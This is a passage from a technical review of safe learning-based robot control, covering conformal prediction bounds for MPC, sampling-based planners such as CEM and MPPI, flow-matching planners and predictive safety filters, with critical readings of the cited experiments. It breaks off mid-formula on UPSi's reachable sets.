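The 5% violation probability is an average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer has only one. For continuously distributed, independent errors, the violation probability for a given set of 199 errors follows a beta distribution with mean 5% and standard deviation 1.5%. It exceeds 7% in about one set out of ten. Choosing the 196th smallest error instead of the 190th keeps the violation probability below 5% with 99% confidence. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends the connection between the two methods to the scenario-discarding schemes common in MPC, and adds a rule for combining the certificates of several parts of a system.

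### How control breaks exchangeability

Suppose that 190 of the 199 calibration errors come from a car on straight roads, and the other nine, all larger, come from bends. The bound is the 190th smallest error, which is then the largest from a straight road. It covers nearly all driving on straight roads and fails in bends, yet its average coverage is 95%. If a planner chooses a route with bends half the time, the bound will hold only about half the time.

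Conformal coverage is an average over the situations in the calibration data. It is not guaranteed for the car's current state, and it changes when the controller visits states that differ from those in the data. The planner is likely to steer the car into such states, because it searches for actions that the model predicts will work well, and some actions look good only because the model is wrong about them. Widening the safety margin around obstacles can also send the car along a route that the calibration runs never took.

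Consecutive errors within a run also tend to be similar, so 199 errors from one drive carry less information than one error from each of 199 separate drives. Zieglmeier and colleagues therefore store only errors that are far enough apart in time that they can assume independence.

### One score for a whole trajectory

If the runs are independent and each counts as a single data point, the errors within a run can be correlated in any way. The engineer records 199 runs, takes the largest error in each, and uses the 190th smallest of these maxima as the bound. For a new run from the same distribution, the error stays below this bound at every step with probability 95%. The number of steps does not change the required rank.

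Errors usually grow over the prediction horizon, so a single bound for all steps would be too wide for the early ones. Dividing each error by the typical error size at that step before taking the maximum avoids this. These typical sizes must be estimated from separate data, because fitting them to the calibration runs would make those runs look more predictable than a new run.

Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, use such a score to guarantee safety for a whole run with feedback. They assume that the matrices $A$ and $B$ of the linear system are known and that only the distribution of the disturbances is not. With the feedback rule from tube MPC, the gap $e$ between the true and the planned state follows

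$$e_{k+1} = (A+BK)\,e_k + w_k .$$

The plan does not appear in this equation, so the planner cannot change the distribution of the errors. Before operation, the engineer can run recorded disturbance sequences through the equation to get error trajectories that are exchangeable with the one that will occur online. To preserve exchangeability, each new plan must start from the state the previous plan predicted, and the measured state can affect the new plan only through the objective function.

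The method was tested on a simulated inverted pendulum over 100 steps, with a permitted violation probability of 10%. Of 750 disturbance sequences, 250 were used to estimate the typical error at each step and 500 to calibrate the bound. When the controller received only noisy measurements of the angle, 92.3% of 1,000 new error trajectories stayed within the bound, close to the intended 90%. The constraints held in 99% of runs, more than the required 90%, because the pendulum's target was not at the edge of the allowed region. A comparison method based on Chebyshev's and Boole's inequalities would have needed a margin of 49 standard deviations.

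This guarantee covers the whole closed loop, but it would no longer hold if $A$ and $B$ were learned. The model error would then depend on the planned states and actions, so the equation for $e$ would again include the plan.

In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026), the prediction errors depend on the plan, so the method gives each planning problem (a start, a goal and a set of obstacles) a worst-case score. The score is the largest distance between the predicted and true trajectories over all plans that solve the problem according to the model, so the error of whichever plan the planner picks is at most the score. The planner enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the goal by the conformal bound, and any plan it finds still works on the real system with the chosen probability.

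Natraj and colleagues could not run every possible plan, so they ran ten for each of 100 calibration problems. The bound therefore relies on one of the ten being about as bad as the plan the robot eventually follows. They tested the method on 100 new problems, each with five random obstacles. The systems were a simulated car that moved 5–20% more slowly than its model assumed and a planar quadrotor with a neural-network model and random disturbances. At a target of 90%, all the quadrotor plans that the planner found reached the goal without a collision, compared with about 55% without the margin.

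These success rates exclude problems for which the planner found no plan, which happened more often at higher targets. The theorem averages over all problems, so if the planner solves only half of them, a 10% failure rate overall could mean a 20% rate among the plans it returns. The guarantee covers one complete plan, which the robot executes without feedback or replanning.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, instead fix the controller before calibration. Their method, ReCORS, trains a neural-network controller together with a learned dynamics model, rewarding the controller for good performance and for predictions that stay clear of unsafe states. They then run the trained controller 1,000 times and calculate how far the true state is from the predicted state at each step. They use these distances to build a reachable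 set for each step, and a start state passes the safety check if none of its sets contains an unsafe state.

Since the same controller produces the calibration runs and the later ones, exchangeability holds as long as the start states come from the same distribution. The guarantee covers a fixed number of closed-loop steps and expires if anyone retrains the controller. Let $\hat p$ be the fraction of $N$ sampled start states that pass. The stated lower limit on the probability of a safe run is

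$$\Big(\hat p - \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\Big)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta).$$

With the paper's settings of $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is at most 83%, even if every start state passes.

The theorem assumes that the conformal bound holds with probability $1-\alpha$ for every fixed start state, but split conformal prediction guarantees this probability only on average over start states. Errors could be concentrated in the start states that pass the check. By Boole's inequality, the average guarantee still implies safety with probability at least $p-\alpha$, rather than $p(1-\alpha)$, where $p$ is the true fraction of start states that pass. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and half of the start states pass, this lower bound is 40%, only slightly below the original 45%.

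In seven simulated environments, ReCORS generally gave the strongest safety guarantees among controllers that also performed their task. On a cart that balances a pole, it guaranteed safety with high probability for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while five other learning methods had no useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Two other methods matched its guarantees on quadrotors, but only because their controllers had learned to keep the quadrotors almost in place.

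Ma and colleagues also compared a trajectory-level score with separate per-step bounds combined by Boole's inequality. The two gave almost the same results in most environments, and the separate bounds did better on one quadrotor. A trajectory-level score matters most when calibration runs are scarce, because separate bounds become infinite when there are too few runs for the number of steps. With 1,000 runs and a total risk of 10%, they remain finite for up to 100 steps.

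### Giving nearby errors more weight

If errors differ between regions, a bound for a bend should rely mainly on errors from bends. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration error a weight and takes the smallest bound for which the errors no larger than it make up at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new error, which is unknown and so is treated as infinite.

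In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) weight an error recorded at distance $d_i$ from the planned state and action by $\rho^{d_i}$, with $\rho$ at most 1, and give the imaginary error weight 1. If all the calibration data are far away, their total weight is too small and the bound becomes infinite. For $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is finite only if the weights of the real errors sum to at least 19. A second neural network predicts the direction and size of the error at each state and action, and the conformal step scales this prediction to reach the required coverage.

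Even with the weights, coverage falls below $1-\alpha$ by a gap that depends on how much the error distribution at each calibration point differs from the one at the planned point. To bound the gap, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that this difference grows by at most a constant $L_D$ per unit of distance. This is another slope limit, on the error distribution instead of the residual, and they do not offer a way to establish it from data. If $L_D$ is 0.1 and the weighted average distance is 0.5, the bound on the gap is 0.1 for each step, and over 15 steps the guarantee becomes empty.

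The controller uses the bounds in a tube around a 15-step plan and optimises the plan and its feedback together through system level synthesis. It permits a risk of 0.1/15 at each step, so a whole plan is safe with probability 90%, minus the gaps and a further term for the width of the tube. The paper also gives a closed-loop guarantee in which the first-step risks of successive plans add up. Even with no gaps, this sum reaches 100% after 150 replans, so the guarantee is useful only for short runs.

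In the main car experiment, the training data came from two separate regions, and the simulated car had to cross the area between them, where its steering and acceleration behaved differently. MPC without margins failed in two of ten runs, a version with the same error bound in every direction failed in one, and the full method failed in none. On a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables, the full method succeeded in eight of ten runs and MPC without margins in four. One of the full method's two failures was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision. Adding the margins increased the computing time per step from about 53 to 127 ms for the car and from 63 to 222 ms for the quadcopter.

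Ten runs are too few to estimate a failure probability, but another test checked the error bounds directly. When a car started in a region the training data did not cover, its prediction errors at first exceeded the bounds. The errors came within the bounds as the controller added new measurements to the calibration set. This happened sooner with a smaller set because each new measurement had more influence. The weighting therefore did not provide the intended coverage when the car first entered the new region.

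### Adjusting the error level during operation

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, makes no assumption about the distribution. It adjusts the error level after each step. Let $e_k$ be 1 if the last error exceeded its bound and 0 otherwise. The next error level is

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \gamma(\alpha - e_k).$$

With a target of $\alpha = 0.1$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, which widens the next bound, and a hit raises it by 0.005. One miss therefore cancels nine hits. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

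$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} e_k = \alpha + \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T}.$$

The level cannot go far outside 0 to 1, because at 0 the bound covers every possible error and at 1 it covers none. The last term therefore vanishes over time, and the long-run share of misses equals $\alpha$ for any sequence of errors.

This guarantee holds for the closed loop but not for any particular step. A method that ignored the data and alternated between bounds that cover every error and bounds that cover none could meet it. The misses may also cluster, for instance just after the road turns icy. When the bound covers every possible error, the planner may have no action that satisfies the constraint.

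In *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments*, Wu, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a controller that predicts the safety margin after the next action and requires it to exceed the current error bound. They assume that some action, such as emergency braking, always meets this requirement. A violation can then happen only if the error bound fails, so the long-run share of steps with a violation is at most $\alpha$. They also change the update so that a serious violation widens the bound more than a slight one. If $c_k$ is the cost of a violation, between 0 and 1, they replace $e_k$ by $e_k(1+\beta c_k)$. This limits the average violation cost to $\alpha/\beta$.

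Both versions were tested for 10,000 steps on four simulated systems, with tasks that rewarded the controller for leaving the allowed region. The table below shows some of the results for a car driving up a hill. Lower values are better in the last three columns.

| Version | Target $\alpha$ | Steps with a violation | Average violation cost | Task cost (in thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 5.98% | 0.0038 | −2.06 |
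| Cost-aware | 0.1 | 1.53% | 0.0008 | −1.91 |
| Standard | 0.01 | 0.89% | 0.0002 | −1.94 |
| Cost-aware | 0.01 | 0.30% | 0.0001 | −1.88 |

At the same target, the cost-aware version had far fewer violations. But the standard version with a target of 0.01 did better on all three measures than the cost-aware version with a target of 0.1. Much of the improvement on this system may therefore come from greater caution, which lowering $\alpha$ would also provide. Responding to severity has a clearer benefit when the dynamics change suddenly. In one simulated oscillator example, the cost-aware controller recovered after a single violation, while the standard one had ten over the same period.

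## Planners that search by sampling action sequences

Most of the planners described so far handle constraints with a numerical solver that follows gradients through the model. A planner can also draw many random action sequences, simulate each one with the learned model, and concentrate the search on those that score well. Poyrazoglu, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control* that such methods need neither convex nor differentiable costs. This suits neural-network models and allows a collision to count as a cost of 1. The simulations are independent, so a graphics processor can run thousands at once. In *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*, Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) simulated 10,000 sequences about 150 times a second for their miniature racing car.

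### The cross-entropy method and path integral control

The cross-entropy method keeps a normal distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a variance for every planned action. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the distribution.
2. Simulate each sequence with the model and score the result.
3. Keep the best few, called the elites.
4. Set the mean and variance to those of the elites.

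The distribution narrows after a few rounds, and the controller applies the first action of the best sequence. In *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) draw 500 sequences of eight actions, keep 12, and repeat this about eight times at every control step.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) starts from a current plan $v$ and adds random noise $\epsilon^m$ to make each new sequence. If sequence $m$ has cost $S^m$, the plan moves by a weighted average of the noise:

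$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{\sum_m w_m\,\epsilon^m}{\sum_m w_m}, \qquad w_m = e^{-S^m/\lambda}.$$

Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ gives more weight to the lowest-cost sequences. For three sequences with costs 1, 2 and 4, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 71%, 26% and 4%, while a temperature of 10 gives 38%, 34% and 28%.

Both methods sample action sequences near their current plan. When Poyrazoglu and colleagues placed the goal behind a robot whose current plan led forwards, MPPI's 2,048 samples stayed close to that plan. If none of the samples is safe, the planner has no safe plan to choose.

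MPPI also executes an average of its samples, and the average of safe plans may be unsafe near obstacles. The version of the cross-entropy method in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) likewise returns the mean of the final distribution. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) uses the average only to recentre the search, then draws and checks a new batch and executes the best single sequence in it.

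### Penalties and rankings

The simplest way to include a constraint is to subtract a penalty from a plan's score for each predicted violation. The planner can still choose a plan that violates the constraint if the plan's reward outweighs the penalty, so how strictly the constraint is enforced depends on the penalty weight.

In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints*, Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues (2026) tested this on a task where a lane leads to the goal through a forbidden disc. The robot can reach the goal only by leaving the lane or crossing the disc. When both constraints had the same weight, the robot crossed the disc in all 20 runs at every value they tried from 0.05 to 2. At a weight of 5, it reached the goal in only two runs. When the disc was weighted 25 times as heavily as the lane, the robot took the intended detour every time. But in a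 second task, where the robot pushes a block, the best weights changed when the researchers altered the task.

Wen and Topcu introduced the constrained cross-entropy method in 2018 to tune a controller's parameters. It ranks candidates by how badly they violate the constraints and considers reward only once enough of them are feasible, which avoids weighing reward against safety. Liu and colleagues apply the idea to action sequences, choosing the elites only from sequences that satisfy the constraints. If a batch has none, they choose the sequences with the lowest violation cost.

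Suppose only four of 500 sequences are safe and the planner keeps 12 elites. If the planner penalizes unsafe sequences, at least eight of the elites are still unsafe, and they shift the next batch towards unsafe sequences. Liu and colleagues' method keeps only the four safe ones. In a simulated navigation task, it violated constraints 16 times in the first 10,000 training steps, compared with 184 for a planner with a penalty. With more obstacles, the counts were 231 and 746. Its reward was slightly lower.

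Ranking feasible plans above infeasible ones can leave the task undone. In the lane task, the constrained method never left the lane or touched the disc, but it also never reached the goal. If both constraints protect people, standing still is the right behavior. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues address cases where some constraints may be violated. Their planner filters the sequences by each constraint in order of priority. When no remaining sequence satisfies a constraint, the planner chooses those that violate it least. Task progress can be one of the constraints.

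They also ran the block-pushing task twice, first with the exact simulator and then with a learned world model that predicts image features. In the second test, small networks used these features to estimate constraint violations and the distance to the goal.

| Planner | Exact: final distance to goal | Exact: steps in obstacle | Learned: final distance to goal | Learned: steps in obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
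| Feasible plans first | 21 pixels | 0.4% | 105 pixels | 0.4% |
| Task, then obstacle, then lane | 21 pixels | 0.5% | 58 pixels | 10.4% |
| One penalty weight | 17 pixels | 19.5% | 22 pixels | 34.8% |

The prioritised planner entered the obstacle about 20 times as often with the learned model. Some of this increase may come from the search using 300 samples per round instead of 1,200.

### Checking every step of a rollout

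Ranking sequences correctly requires accurate predictions. Liu and colleagues predict the outcome of each sequence with four or five neural networks and count a violation at a step if any network predicts one, so a sequence is feasible only if no network predicts a violation. This catches errors only where the networks disagree. The penalty planner in their comparison used the same networks, so the results mainly test the ranking.

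Yin and colleagues' Shield-MPPI adds a barrier condition. It uses a function $h$ that is non-negative on the safe set, and penalises a rollout whenever

$$h(x_{k+1}) < \alpha\,h(x_k),$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, $h$ may fall from 1 to 0.9 in one step, but a fall to 0.5 costs the rollout a penalty even though the state is still safe. The planner can therefore react to a fast approach to the boundary without simulating far ahead. After MPPI has computed its plan, a few gradient steps adjust the first actions to reduce any remaining violations. The number of steps is fixed, so this repair is a heuristic and may leave some violations in place.

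In simulated races with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function, Shield-MPPI crashed in 2% of runs and plain MPPI in 46%. A hypothetical MPPI whose car always reached the predicted state still crashed in 31%. Most of plain MPPI's crashes therefore seem to come from the poor cost function, so the test shows less about robustness to prediction errors. On a real car driving over bumps that were not in its model, Shield-MPPI averaged 4.61 m/s without a collision using 20 samples, while plain MPPI averaged 4.30 m/s using 10,000.

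The function $h$ in these tests measures only how far the car is from the centre line. A car near the edge and heading outwards may have no action that meets the condition. Control barrier functions have to rule out such states.

Kaypak and colleagues learn both the dynamics and the barrier function from data. They simulate each action sequence with several random rollouts, or particles, and reject it if any particle violates the barrier condition at any step. To keep the search going, they replace the actions up to the violation with the start of a safe sequence from the same batch. After five failed attempts to find a safe sequence, the planner drops the task objective and maximises only the predicted safety margin.

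They also calculate how much slack covers model error. Let $L_h$ be a limit on the slope of $h$. If the model's mean prediction is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_\mu$ and it understates the spread of the next state by at most $\varepsilon_q$, the condition holds on the real system when the model satisfies it with a slack of

$$L_h(\varepsilon_\mu + \varepsilon_q).$$

With the paper's $L_h = 1$ and errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the slack has to be 0.03. The planner only requires the slack to be nonnegative. Training encourages a larger margin on the recorded data, but nothing enforces it for the states and actions in a new plan.

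### Plans that pass by luck

Simulation becomes a weaker test when the planner chooses among many plans. Suppose a plan violates a constraint with probability 20%, and the planner simulates it 20 times with random noise. All 20 rollouts are safe with probability $0.8^{20} \approx 0.012$, so the test nearly always catches a single such plan. But among 500 such plans, about six will look safe in every rollout, and about 164 will if the planner simulates each plan only five times.

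The search tends to favour risky plans that happen to show no violations. Cutting a corner is faster than driving round it, so these plans often score better than safe ones. They then become elites, and the planner draws the next batch around them.

To correct this, the planner settles on one plan and simulates it again with new noise. A plan with a 20% risk of violation has a 1.2% chance of passing 20 new rollouts, regardless of its earlier results. If 100 new rollouts show no violation, the risk under the model is below 3% with 95% confidence. But if the planner rechecks many plans and keeps whichever one passes, that plan may again have passed by luck. Scenario bounds account for the choice of plan in advance by requiring more samples.

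Sampling more rollouts from a model cannot reveal the model's own errors. If the model overestimates how hard the car can brake, as in the earlier stopping example, a plan that starts braking 0.30 m from the wall passes every check, but the real car needs 0.33 m to stop and crashes.

Selection also favors plans for which such errors are larger than average. If 500 plans would all just touch an obstacle, and the model's errors in predicted clearance are independent with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the plan with the largest predicted clearance will appear to miss the obstacle by about 30 cm. Rechecking that plan with the same model gives the same result. A model trained on separate data may reveal part of the error, and some safety filters keep plans in regions where the model is accurate.

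### Reacting to measured prediction errors

MPPI can reduce this effect by raising its temperature $\lambda$, which spreads the weight over more plans. Yoon and Kim show in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) that if model error changes each plan's cost by at most $\Delta$, the weights change by at most $2\Delta/\lambda$ in total. Their controller compares each prediction with the next measurement. When the error grows, it raises the temperature, enlarges the obstacles, increases the penalty and samples closer to the current plan.

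In simulation, a point mass whose motors responded much more slowly than the model assumed reached its goal without a violation in 94% of 50 runs, compared with 64% for plain MPPI. For a robot arm with wrong masses in its model, the figures were 96% and 56%. The controller combined all four changes, so the results do not show which of them mattered.

The experiments also used much smaller margins than the theory requires. With the point-mass settings and a 40-step horizon, the formula gives a margin more than 600 times the measured error, but the controller used a margin equal to that error, capped at 1 m. The results support the method as a heuristic, but the probability bound does not apply to them.

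### Generative planners

In *SAD-Flower*, Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2026) start from a planner that uses flow matching, which trains a neural network to turn random noise gradually into a trajectory resembling those in a data set. They argue that this planner avoids exploiting model errors because it does not search for the best score under a model, but the trajectories it generates can still violate constraints or contain steps that the system cannot perform.

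SAD-Flower runs the network uncorrected at first, then adds the smallest correction that satisfies a set of barrier and Lyapunov conditions. The barrier conditions push every planned state and action into its allowed set. The Lyapunov condition shrinks the mismatch between each planned state and the one that the dynamics model predicts from the previous state and action. The conditions become stricter as generation proceeds, so that the finished trajectory satisfies all of them. The proof of this assumes that a suitable correction always exists, as it did in all the experiments.

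If the dynamics model is learned, the real trajectory drifts away from the plan. With a largest one-step error of $\zeta$ and a Lipschitz constant of $L$ for the model, the drift after $k$ steps has the same form of bound as the balls around sampled GP trajectories:

$$\xi_k = \zeta\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

For $\zeta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, the bound is 0.1 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 50. For $L = 1.1$, it is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50. The bound grows like a tube without feedback, because the system follows the planned actions without correction.

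An engineer can set the margin by keeping each planned state at least $\xi_k$ inside the constraints, or by making the barrier condition stricter in proportion to $\xi_k$. The paper prints the added term in the barrier condition with a minus sign, which would loosen the condition, but the sign must be a plus for the argument to hold. Huang and colleagues report that their experiments needed no additional tightening.

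In a simulated task where a one-legged robot has to hop forwards with its torso below a height of 1.6, SAD-Flower's plans never exceeded the limit. Plans from flow matching alone exceeded it by 0.11 on average and earned about 10% more reward. Generating plans and discarding the unsafe ones still gave an average violation of 0.14, because the network was trained without the height limit and rarely produced a plan that met it. These figures are for planned trajectories and do not measure how often the robot would break the limit when carrying out the plans.

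Huang and colleagues also trained the dynamics model on less and less data. Violations stayed at zero with 1% of the data, but with 0.1% the average violation was 0.07.

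## Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans much as MPC does, but only to check an action another controller has proposed. It searches for a plan that starts with this action, satisfies the constraints and ends in the terminal set. If it finds one, it applies the action. Otherwise it applies the closest action for which such a plan exists.

Checking that a system can stay safe requires a shorter planning horizon than performing its task. Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* that a short horizon is enough to check that a car can still brake to a low speed, while a comfortable ride requires planning much further ahead.

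### The optimisation problem

Let $u_{\text{prop}}$ be the proposed action and $\hat f$ the whole prediction model, including any learned part. At each time step the filter measures the state $x_0$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_0-u_{\text{prop}}\| \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=\hat f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal{X},\;\; u_i\in\mathcal{U},\;\; x_N\in\mathcal{S}_f ,$$

where $\mathcal{S}_f$ is the terminal set. Only $u_0$ appears in the objective. The later actions do nothing for the task and only show that the system can still reach safety after $u_0$.

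A car approaches a wall at 1 m/s and can brake at up to 2 m/s², with a time step of 0.1 seconds. At 0.40 m from the wall, its controller proposes to hold the speed. The filter allows this because the car would then be 0.30 m away and need 0.25 m to stop. One step later, holding the speed again would leave only 0.20 m, so the filter must brake at about 0.95 m/s² or more for the car to stop before the wall. If it brakes at this minimum, the car can then avoid the wall only by braking at full force, so the filter does that until the car stops, whatever the controller proposes.

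### When the filter finds no new plan

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) develops the scheme for linear systems with bounded disturbances. Once the system reaches the terminal set, a backup controller must keep it within the constraints but may let it leave the set. Engineers can therefore use any region they already know to be safe as the terminal set. The drawback is that the planning problem may have a solution at one step and none at the next.

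The filter handles this by storing its last valid plan:

1. If the problem has a solution, apply its first action and store the plan.
2. If it has none, apply the next action of the stored plan, with a feedback correction for the gap between the measured and the planned state.
3. If the stored plan has run out, apply the backup controller.

The filter retries the problem at every step, so it can accept proposed actions again as soon as it finds a new plan.

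The safety proof shows by induction that the filter always has a safe way to continue. This is true at the start if the first problem has a solution or the system is already in the terminal set. Suppose it is true at some step. If the filter finds a new plan at the next step, it can safely follow that plan and then switch to the backup controller. If it finds none, it can follow the rest of the stored plan, which still satisfies the constraints because the true state lies within the tube around the planned state. The stored plan also ends in the terminal set, where the backup controller takes over.

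Unlike the shifted-plan proof for tubes, this argument holds even if the optimisation problem becomes unsolvable. It also holds if the solver runs out of time, provided that the filter detects this and uses the stored plan. If the terminal set is invariant, the problem stays solvable and the filter can work without the fallback.

### How model error enters

The linear filter treats all model error as a disturbance from a known bounded set. Its tube has the same cross-section at every step, and the feedback keeps the gap between the true and planned states inside that cross-section. In the scalar example $x_{k+1}=1.2x_k+u_k+d_k$ with $|d_k|\le 0.05$, the feedback halves the gap at each step and the disturbance adds at most 0.05, so a gap that starts within 0.1 stays within 0.1. The plan may therefore start up to 0.1 away from the measured state. Planned states must stay within 0.9 of zero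 and planned actions within 0.43.

Suppose the state is 0.6 and a learned controller proposes the action 0.3. The next state could be as high as 1.07, beyond the limit of 1. With a horizon of at least three steps, the filter reduces the action to 0.23, the largest value that keeps the state within the limit for every possible error. In the worst case, the state then reaches 1, and the filter allows no action above $-0.25$ at the next step because a larger action could push the state past the limit.

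Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no bounded set can contain all its possible values. The probabilistic version by Wabersich and colleagues therefore splits the error of the linear model into model error and noise. Bayesian inference from data gives a set that contains the model error for all states and actions at once with a chosen probability. The tube accounts for the noise only with a chosen probability, so the resulting guarantee is a chance constraint at each step, not for the whole run. The guarantee also depends on the prior, because the set may not contain the model error if the prior assigns the real system a very low probability.

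### The nonlinear filter

A linear model with one error bound for all states needs a bound large enough to cover the worst error at any state. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) instead plan with a nonlinear Bayesian model and constrain plans to regions where the model is accurate. For each planned state and action, the model gives a set of plausible errors, and the filter accepts the plan only if every such set fits inside a small allowed set.

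The filter also tightens the constraints along the plan. At step $i$ the allowed region keeps a fraction $1-\epsilon_i$ of its size, with

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\big(1+\sqrt{\rho}+\dots+\sqrt{\rho}^{\,i-1}\big).$$

Here $\sqrt{\rho}$ is the factor by which some feedback law could shrink a deviation from the plan in one step. The proof requires only that such a law exists, and the filter never computes it, so the fallback is different. If the filter finds no plan with $N$ steps, it looks for one with $N-1$ steps from the measured state, then $N-2$, until the system reaches the terminal set. A shorter plan is guaranteed to exist because the unknown feedback law would steer the system back towards the old plan.

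The constraints then hold over the whole run with the chosen probability. The theorem requires the allowed errors to be small enough relative to $\epsilon$, and the set of plausible errors to change slowly enough between neighbouring states. Wabersich and Zeilinger acknowledge that these limits may be hard to compute. They choose $\rho$ and $\epsilon$ by experiment and test the choice on simulated systems drawn from the Bayesian model. This test cannot reveal an error that all the drawn systems share.

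One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up without passing the top by more than 10 degrees. The filter's first model came from 10 data points near the hanging position. Without a filter, the learning algorithm significantly exceeded the limit. With the filter, the algorithm moved the pendulum cautiously and achieved a full swing-up only after the filter received a model trained on the 18,000 data points from the first experiment.

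The tightening can be demanding. With the chosen values $\rho=0.999$ and $\epsilon=0.02$ and a horizon of 50 steps, the formula leaves about 1% of the original terminal set for the last planned state. The original set allowed 30 degrees to either side of hanging straight down, so the plan has to end within about 0.4 degrees of that position.

In a second simulation, a quadrotor learned to approach a landing position 0.2 m above the ground without going below 0.175 m. The terminal set was any height above 1.5 m, from which a simple controller could keep the quadrotor safe. With the filter, all 240 learning episodes satisfied the constraints. Without it, the quadrotor touched the ground many times under the same learning algorithm. The training data came from flights at a safe altitude. On a real quadrotor, such data would not capture the extra lift near the ground, and a Bayesian model without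 a term for this effect could make wrong predictions there with low estimated uncertainty.

### A miniature race car

In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) tested the filter on a real 1:28-scale car on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter ran 80 times a second and planned 60 steps, or 0.75 seconds, ahead. Its objective included the distance to the proposed action and a small penalty on rapid changes. Without such a penalty, a filter can switch back and forth when the car is at the edge of the track.

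The terminal set consisted of states close to steady driving along the centre line. Tearle and colleagues computed it for 21 track curvatures, then searched for counterexamples from 1,000 random starting points and found none. The set is invariant only while the curvature stays constant. They did not account for changes in curvature between segments, since the car handled them in practice. They also made the track limits and the terminal set soft constraints, which the solver may violate with a large penalty, so that it would always return a plan.

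In one experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick, first normally and then deliberately failing to steer round corners or swerving towards the wall. The filter mostly left the normal driving unchanged and kept the car on the track during the deliberate errors. In another experiment, a neural network learned to imitate an MPC controller. The network drove the car while the filter corrected unsafe actions, and it trained on the actions the MPC controller would have taken in the states the car visited. At first the network cut corners and the filter corrected it often, but after a few rounds of training the filter hardly intervened.

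Tearle and colleagues show the driven trajectories but do not count violations. Their study is good evidence that a predictive filter can run fast enough for aggressive driving. However, their filter used a physical car model with tyre forces and had no margin for model error, so the study does not test the methods for learned dynamics.

### Safe corrections that ruin the task

The safe action closest to the proposed one can be a poor choice for the task. Koller and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves along the integers. When the agent is at 0 and its controller proposes a forbidden move, the closest safe action leaves it stuck there, although the best safe state is only one step away. This happens, for example, if the reward is highest at the unsafe state 1, second highest at $-1$ and lowest at 0. The controller then proposes $+1$ at every step, and the agent stays at 0 each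 time because staying put is closer to $+1$ than moving to $-1$.

SafeMPC avoids the problem by requiring its task plan and safety plan to begin with the same action. In the integer example, it would compare the safe first actions by their reward and move to $-1$. However, the task controller must then be a planner that shares the optimisation problem, so it cannot be a human driver or an arbitrary neural network.

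The objection applies mainly to controllers designed without the filter. Such a controller, or a person with a joystick, can get stuck. Hsu and colleagues' argument that a perfect filter does not reduce performance assumes that the designer optimises the controller with the filter in place. A controller trained this way would learn to propose $-1$, because proposing $+1$ earns nothing. In both of their simulations, Wabersich and Zeilinger also penalised the learning algorithm for every correction by the filter. In the quadrotor task this penalty was large, and the final controller flew its whole approach without any correction.

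### A filter built on a neural-network ensemble

The Bayesian models in these filters need suitable features or a kernel. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, use an ensemble instead. Their filter, UPSi, combines the noise variances that the networks predict into one estimate $s_a^2$ and measures the disagreement between their mean predictions as a second variance $s_e^2$. For a single state variable, its measure of certainty is the share of the total variance that comes from noise:

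$$g=\frac{s_a^2}{s_a^2+s_e^2}.$$

With several variables, UPSi uses a matrix version of this ratio and averages over the variables. A value near 1 means the networks' disagreement is small compared with the noise. UPSi requires the certainty of every planned state and action to be at least a threshold $\xi$, which stops the filter from relying on plans that look safe only because the model is wrong.

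For a noise standard deviation of 0.10, a disagreement of 0.03 gives a certainty of 0.92 and a disagreement of 0.05 gives 0.80. A threshold of 0.9 accepts the first and rejects the second. Because the certainty measures disagreement relative to the noise, the same threshold allows larger disagreements in noisier systems. The certainty also rises if the networks overestimate the noise. With an estimate of 0.20 instead of 0.10, the disagreement of 0.05 would give a certainty of 0.94 and be accepted.

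The reachable sets are ellipsoids around the planned trajectory. For one state variable, the radius follows

$$r_{i+1}=|F|\,r_i+c\,s_a+e(r_i),$$

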